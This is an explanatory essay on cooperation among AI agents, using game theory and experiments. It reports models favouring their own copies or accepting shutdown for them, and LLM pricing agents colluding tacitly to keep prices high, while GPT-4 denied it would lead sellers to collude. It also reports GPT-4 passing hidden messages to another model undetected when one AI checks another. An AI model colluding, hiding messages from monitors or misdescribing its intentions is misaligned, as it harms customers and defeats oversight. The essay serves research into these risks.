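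Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that repeated games may also fail to produce cooperation if agents don't care about the reputation of their future continuations. We can add this to the repeated book swap, where tit for tat sustains cooperation if the chance *p* of another round is above one third. If an agent values its continuation's payoff at only a fraction *w* of its own, *p* × *w* has to be above one third instead. With a 90% chance of another round, *w* has to be above 0.37.

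An agent that cares only about its principal avoids this problem, because the same person gains or loses in every round. Traders could also attach the reputation to the principal, but that would not work for agents that have no principal and earn money to pay for their own computing, like those Perrault and Wilder simulate.

Copies also complicate Nash equilibrium, which depends on whether a player could gain by changing only its own choice. If two agents run identical software on identical information, with no randomness, neither can change its choice alone. Decision theorists disagree about what such an agent should do in a one-off book swap. In *causal* decision theory, the agent considers only what its choice would cause. It can't influence its copy, so it keeps its book. In *evidential* decision theory, the agent also treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. If the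 two make the same choice with probability *m*, sending is worth 1.5*m* − 0.5 and keeping is worth 1.5 − 1.5*m*. The agent therefore sends its book if *m* is above two thirds.

### Why would an agent help its copy?

Perrault and Wilder were partly motivated by incidents in which OpenAI's models cooperated during training, often in ways that made an individual model less likely to complete its task. The models might have cared about the group's success, or each might have helped the others only because they shared its goals. If the models' interests diverged, their behavior would distinguish these explanations, because only a model that cared about its copies for their own sake would keep helping them.

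To separate such explanations, Perrault and Wilder put three language models in a simulated world where each model instance had to pay 10 credits per round to keep running. In each trial, a model divided tasks and credits between itself and another model. They varied how they described the other model and whether future partners would see the choice. In some trials, they said the model's score would be its average over many runs.

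| Model | Basic version | Choices are public | Score is an average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Values credits for its copies, or for models with similar goals, as much as its own | Gives more to others | Becomes much more selfish |
| GLM 5.3 | Shows some concern for all partners | Gives more to less similar models | Becomes more selfish |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Values nearly every partner's credits as much as its own | Hardly changes | Favours its copies over others |

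A model that responds to publicity is probably cooperating to get something in return, so GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 seem to cooperate partly for their reputations. Fable's generosity seems not to depend on reputation. Its behaviour in the last column also makes strategic sense. For example, if an instance can take 10 credits or give its copy 40, and its copies face the same choice in other runs, a model that always gives will average more credits than one that always takes.

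GPT-5.6 Sol was often willing to be shut down so that another model could receive 10,000 credits when Perrault and Wilder called that model its "own continuation", but almost never when they called it its "fork". In both cases, they said that the other model had the same weights and the same context. Perrault and Wilder conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol cares more about models that seem closer to itself. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from one based on appropriateness, in which "continuation" suggests a different kind of situation, where sacrifice is the expected behaviour.

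Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behaviour changes easily with how a task is framed, so the results may not carry over to other settings. Some models also noticed that the setting was artificial. GLM 5.3, for example, mentioned in 19% of its responses to the basic version that it might be in a test or simulation. The method may prove more useful than these first results if later models have more stable dispositions.

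### Cooperation from a single number

Similarity can also help agents cooperate even if they don't care about each other. Programs that read each other's code need complete access to it, which competitors seldom allow. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the agents one number that measures how different they are. The paper treats the principals as the players, so the usual definition of equilibrium still applies.

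Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the book swap's payoffs doubled and 1 added. Each principal gives its agent a threshold, and the agent sends its book only if the difference it observes is no higher than that. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, separate for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always send. This is what happens, with the book swap's original payoffs, if the first principal chooses a lower threshold:

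| First agent's threshold | First agent sends | Second agent sends | First principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the first agent keeps its book 20% of the time, which gains its principal 0.1 on average. But the agents are now less similar, so the second agent keeps its book 10% of the time, and the first principal loses 0.15. Neither principal gains by moving away from a threshold of 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once. Constant defection is also an equilibrium.

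Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number measuring how much agents differ can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to code, if the measure is suitable. Learning to cooperate is harder, and two randomly initialised agents that they trained against each other generally ended up defecting. Agents that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

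The similarity score for two agents has to be credible, because a dishonest principal would gain by making its agent look more similar than it is. It also has to measure how similarly the agents make the decision at hand, since copies of one model may act differently under different instructions and unrelated models may act alike. "The same agent" is therefore too vague for a shared vocabulary, and researchers should state whether agents share weights, memories, goals or ways of deciding.

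### Should there be one theory at all?

Gintis called it "scandalous" that researchers tolerate incompatible models of behaviour. Clarke (2007) disagreed, arguing that the behavioural sciences should remain disunified for the foreseeable future. Much of the research on AI agents supports Clarke. Kraus chose a different theory for each kind of problem, and Stone built a football team without looking for an equilibrium. An equation for learning agents is little use for describing a language model that doesn't learn while it plays. A theory that covered all these cases might need so many adjustable parts that it predicted nothing, while a narrower one can be simple, accurate and easy to test.

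The best reply is that different kinds of agents meet in the same market, where each kind's behaviour depends on the others'. Take the version of the book swap in which an agent loses 1 from disapproval if it keeps its book when its partner sends one. An agent does best to send if more than half of its partners do. Suppose that some traders are language models that always send, and the rest are learning agents that start out keeping their books. If 60% of traders are language models, the learners will find that sending gives them a higher payoff, and everyone will end up cooperating. If only 40% are, the learners will go on keeping their books. Neither a theory of learning nor a theory of language models is enough on its own to predict which will happen.

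A pluralist can answer that the two theories only have to exchange a number. One predicts how often the language models send their books, and the other uses that number to predict what the learners do. The theories need a shared definition of "sending" for this, but not a shared theory of choice. The exchange works as long as the language models' behaviour stays fixed. If their users switch to whichever agents earn the most, the learners' choices will also affect which language models remain in the market, and a researcher will have to calculate both changes together.

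## Is cooperation always good, and for whom?

Dafoe and colleagues' definition refers to "joint welfare", so someone has to decide whose gains and losses count and how to compare them. Two researchers can therefore agree on every prediction about how agents will behave and still disagree about whether the agents have solved a cooperation problem. Biologists can leave aside the question of whose welfare counts, because their definition doesn't require the group to benefit. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that cooperation can do harm, so the field needs words for bad cooperation as well as good.

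### Two winners and a loser

Suppose that agents for two delivery companies agree to send all their night deliveries down one street. Each company saves $60 a week, but the noise costs the owner of a guesthouse there $90 a week in lost bookings. Whether this is an improvement depends on the standard:

| Standard | Calculation | Improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, counting all three parties | The owner loses 90 | No |
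| Pareto, counting only the companies | Each gains 60 | Yes |
| Kaldor–Hicks (could the winners compensate the loser?) | 120 is more than 90 | Yes |
| Average welfare, if a dollar matters equally to everyone | (60 + 60 − 90) ÷ 3 = 10 | Yes |
| Average welfare, if a dollar matters twice as much to the owner | (60 + 60 − 180) ÷ 3 = −20 | No |

Dafoe and colleagues write that improving joint welfare is a "relatively well defined and unambiguous" problem for a given situation and set of agents. But whether cooperation improves joint welfare can depend on which agents are included, as the first two rows show. Even with the set fixed, the answer can depend on how we compare one person's dollar with another's, which is the only difference between the last two rows. The average welfare that Sourbut and colleagues use in delegation games depends on the same kind of comparison.

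If each company paid the owner $46 a week, the agreement would meet every standard in the table, because each company would still gain $14 and the owner would gain $2. But the companies have no reason to pay unless the owner can stop them. The Pareto standard also favours whatever is already happening. If the lorries already used the street, moving them elsewhere would cost the companies $120, so that wouldn't be a Pareto improvement either.

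### Cooperation against outsiders

Dafoe and colleagues expect better cooperation to cause harm in three ways: it enables exclusion and collusion, it builds skills that also help with coercion, and the punishment and rivalry that much cooperation depends on have side effects.

Cooperation can harm the people it excludes. Reputation systems on hidden online markets help criminals trust one another, and a more united country may be a greater danger to its rivals. Companies can also work together to transfer wealth to themselves without producing more, which economists call rent seeking.

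Collusion is cooperation that undermines a competition that benefits others. Students who share answers in an exam are colluding, and so are sellers who agree to keep prices high. Societies forbid such cooperation because competition rewards effort, reveals information and helps goods reach the people who value them most.

### Programs that set prices

Economists have studied whether pricing programs collude in a simple simulated market. In each period, every seller sets a price without talking to the others. A product costs 1 to make, and customers prefer cheaper products but do not all switch to the cheapest. The share of customers who buy from a seller with price *p* is:

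exp((2 − *p*) ÷ 0.25) ÷ (1 + the sum of the same exponential for every seller)

The 1 represents customers who buy nothing. With two sellers, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92. The sellers face a social dilemma, because each gains by undercutting a high price but both earn more if neither does.

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested this market with Q-learning, in which a program estimates each price's long-run profit by trial and error. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a while before both returned to the high price. Other researchers objected that programs can appear to collude simply because they have not tried enough alternatives. Q-learning also needs long, costly training, and competitors can exploit it, so it was unclear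 whether companies would use it.

Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw the results of the last 100 periods and its own notes. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit but did not mention collusion or price wars. The agents could not exchange messages.

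The experiment ran 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was about 1.69 with the set that mentioned selling more by undercutting, while the set that only repeated the importance of profit led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. It set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. A shopkeeper might not discover this by asking the model, since GPT-4 said no when the researchers asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

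The researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that had led to higher prices. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers earned about 43% of the extra profit a monopolist could have made.

### Different models in one market

Competing sellers may use models from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market and varied which models they used, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. The collusion index in this table is 0 if sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

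| Models used by the four sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 only | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek Flash only | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 Nano only | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

GPT-5 Nano also rarely cooperated in Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma. Its low index here did not help customers, because its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing. Both sellers and customers did worse than under ordinary competition. A regulator who looked only at profits could mistake this for healthy competition.

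Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and tended to settle at the highest price, which helped keep prices up in mixed markets. When two models shared a market, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. The sellers that gained most priced slightly below Gemini and took some of its customers. A law that punished only the seller that led prices up would therefore miss those that profited most.

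Lee used each company's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models. Whether the sellers colluded also depends on the definition of collusion. Fish and colleagues use the term for any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design, whereas competition law generally requires an agreement. In four of the Gemini-only runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, though they described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. This would count as collusion if high prices were enough, but not if the sellers had to gain from them.

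Successful collusion in this market is also worse than the delivery companies' agreement by the Kaldor–Hicks standard. If all four sellers move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, their combined profit rises by about 0.48. By the formula that Lee uses for customers' welfare, customers lose about 0.66, so the sellers' extra profit would not be enough to compensate them.

Evidence from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from 2017, suggests that similar effects occur outside simulations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Lee notes that margins rose when both competitors used such software but not when only one did. This suggests that the programs' responses to each other mattered, because better demand prediction alone should have helped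 a lone adopter too.

### A name for unwanted cooperation

Hammond and colleagues give unwanted cooperation its own category. They sort failures by whether the agents' goals agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate:

| Failure | Agents' goals | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same, or nearly so | Yes | Two cars make way for an ambulance in incompatible ways |
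| Conflict | Partly opposed | Yes | Agents overfish a shared lake |
| Collusion | Often partly opposed, but sometimes the same | No | Sellers' agents keep prices high |

In a test of the ambulance case, one copy of GPT-3.5 was trained on American driving conventions, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian conventions, which require them to pull over to the left. Before this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. Afterward they failed in 31, though each had learned a rule that works well among drivers who share it.

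These categories are useful because the remedies differ. Better communication can help two cars that want the same thing, but it can also make collusion easier. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems grow more capable, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse. Collusion also matters when developers use one AI system to check another. In a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection 26% of the time.

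What belongs in the third column depends on whose wishes count. Sellers may be happy with agents that keep prices high, while their customers are not. Using the category therefore still requires a value judgement, though it makes that judgement visible.

The definition of conflict also leaves out some harms. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as an outcome that could be better for one party without being worse for another. If both agents in the book swap keep their books, that is a conflict, because both could do better. If one agent keeps its book and also receives the other's, the outcome is not a conflict, because any change would make that agent worse off. A shared vocabulary might reasonably include a separate term for the victim's loss.

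### Promises and threats

Many skills that help agents cooperate also help them coerce others. An agent that understands what a trading partner needs also knows what that partner would not want to lose. Being able to send believable messages helps an agent lie, and being able to make commitments helps it make threats.

Suppose an agent demands $50 from an online shop and threatens to flood it with fake orders if it refuses. The attack would cost the shop $100 and the attacker $1:

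| Outcome | Attacker | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The shop pays | 50 | −50 |
| The attacker carries out the threat | −1 | −100 |

If a shop meets an attacker's demand for payment, both are better off than if the attack went ahead. This counts as cooperation under the definition in Dafoe and colleagues' footnote, which compares an outcome with something worse that could have happened. Most people would call it extortion, because the shop would have been better off if the attacker had never made the demand. To tell trade from extortion, researchers therefore need to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the other party.

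Dafoe and colleagues ask whether some abilities favour cooperation over coercion. One candidate is cheap talk, because an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. Another is the ability to make commitments that require several parties' consent, such as contracts, since a victim would not normally agree to a threat.

Both protect the parties better than they protect outsiders. A price-fixing agreement also has several willing parties. Fish and colleagues mention an Andon Labs experiment in which language models used messages to collude. Commitments that one party can make alone are not always harmful. If the shop could bind itself never to pay, the attacker would lose $1 by attacking, so it would do better not to attack.

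### Punishment and rivalry

Coercion can also support cooperation that most people welcome. Two companies that sign a contract each accept a penalty for breaking it, which lets them trust each other. Many people think that a state needs a monopoly on violence and that parents should be able to stop a child from running into the road.

Tit for tat relies on punishment too, and the pricing agents of Fish and colleagues similarly responded to a competitor's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods. A developer who trains agents to sustain cooperation by retaliating may therefore also be teaching them how to maintain a cartel.

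Rivalry between groups raises a similar problem. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that it has driven many great advances in cooperation, because members of a group have to work together to beat another group. Rivalry is also convenient for training agents, since the task gets harder as opponents improve. But agents that learn teamwork this way may also learn to deceive and threaten opponents.

### Does more cooperative skill do good overall?

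Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to benefit society on balance. They treat this as a starting point for research and support it with two theoretical arguments and a historical one.

Cooperation by definition directly benefits those who cooperate, and any harm to outsiders is indirect. When many people learn to cooperate, the direct benefits may well outweigh that harm. But the harm can also be larger, as in the pricing market, where customers lose 0.66 while sellers gain only 0.48.

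Spreading the skill more widely might not correct this. Customers could band together to demand a discount, but cooperation is usually harder for thousands of customers than for four sellers, just as it was harder in the larger public goods game. Equal improvements in skill could therefore help the sellers more. The argument works better for a private sale like that of the folding bike, which affects few outsiders.

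**Coercive skills cancel out.** Dafoe and colleagues expect improvements in coercion to offset each other, much as two chess players who both improve gain little advantage over each other. They expect improvements in cooperation to add up. They acknowledge that this argument works best when coercion only transfers wealth. For destructive threats, they appeal to deterrence, pointing out that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much less aggressive towards each other.

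Deterrence can make attacks rarer and still raise the expected damage. If the yearly chance of an attack falls from 10% to 1% but the damage per attack rises from 100 to 10,000, the expected yearly damage rises from 10 to 100. Improvements may also be unequal, as when some people in Anthropic's market for second-hand goods had stronger models than others. Hammond and colleagues similarly warn that extortion could become easier and more common if AI improves cyberattacks faster than defences.

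**Larger cooperative groups have prevailed.** Single cells formed bodies, and tribes gave way to cities and states. Dafoe and colleagues take this as evidence that large cooperative structures tend to be more effective than small parasitic or hostile ones. But a structure can last without being good for everyone in it. A state might expand by conquering its neighbours, and we could infer little about their welfare from its success. There is also little evidence in the historical record of how much people lose during such a change, which matters if AI brings one about quickly.

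The hypothesis is most plausible where the people who might lose also gain the skills and can use them effectively, so "widely shared" needs to mean more than giving everyone the same model. In the guesthouse example, a change that raises average welfare could support the hypothesis by one standard of "benefit" and contradict it by another.

### When both agents want to be fair

Even without outsiders, threats or greed, agents may fail to cooperate because they disagree about what is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this problem with a game that has the following payoffs. Suppose a baker and a florist want to share a delivery van, and their agents must independently choose the same timetable:

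| | Florist's agent chooses early | Florist's agent chooses late |
|---|---|---|
| **Baker's agent chooses early** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Baker's agent chooses late** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both timetables are Nash equilibria, and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. Three well-known standards of fairness give different answers:

| Standard | Early | Late | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total (utilitarian) | 5 | 4 | Early |
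| Best result for the worse-off party (egalitarian) | 1 | 2 | Late |
| Highest product of the gains (Nash) | 4 | 4 | Tie |

If the baker's agent follows the utilitarian standard and the florist's the egalitarian one, they choose different timetables and both get 0. Selfishness doesn't cause this failure, because if they swapped standards, each would choose the timetable that was better for the other's principal and both would still get 0.

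The units also matter. Suppose a researcher writes the florist's payoffs in units a tenth as large, so that 1 becomes 10 and 2 becomes 20. Nothing has changed for the florist, but the utilitarian standard now favours late (22 against 14) and the egalitarian standard favours early (4 against 2). Only the Nash standard gives the same result as before, a tie, because both products are now 40.

Some demands are still hard to defend as fair. Suppose one option gives two parties payoffs of 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. The second option has a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for the worse-off party. No standard that treats the parties impartially and respects Pareto improvements would favour it.

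Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents with methods known to produce cooperation, then matched agents that had not trained together. These new pairs still cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate. In bargaining games like the one about the van, they did slightly worse than the original pairs if both agents had learned the same standard, and much worse if they had learned different ones. In another game, some agents mistook a partner with a different standard for a cheat and punished it.

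The researchers then gave agents a list of acceptable standards and let them switch when a partner seemed to be following another one. Agents then failed to agree only if their lists had nothing in common. But flexibility has a price. Suppose two flexible agents end up with each timetable half the time. The baker and the florist can also tell their agents to insist on the standard that suits them:

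| | Florist's agent is flexible | Florist's agent insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| **Baker's agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Baker's agent insists on the highest total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The dispute about fairness has become a game of Chicken, a contest over who will give way. Each principal gains by insisting if the other's agent is flexible, but both get nothing if both insist.

These experiments used simple learning agents that knew each other's payoffs. Agents built on language models could discuss their standards before choosing, though each principal would still have a reason to make its agent stubborn. One possible compromise is to choose the timetable by a coin toss that both agents can see. This gives the baker 3 and the florist 1.5 on average, which has a higher Nash product (4.5) than either timetable. The utilitarian would prefer the early timetable every time and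 the egalitarian the late one, but both would rank the coin toss second.
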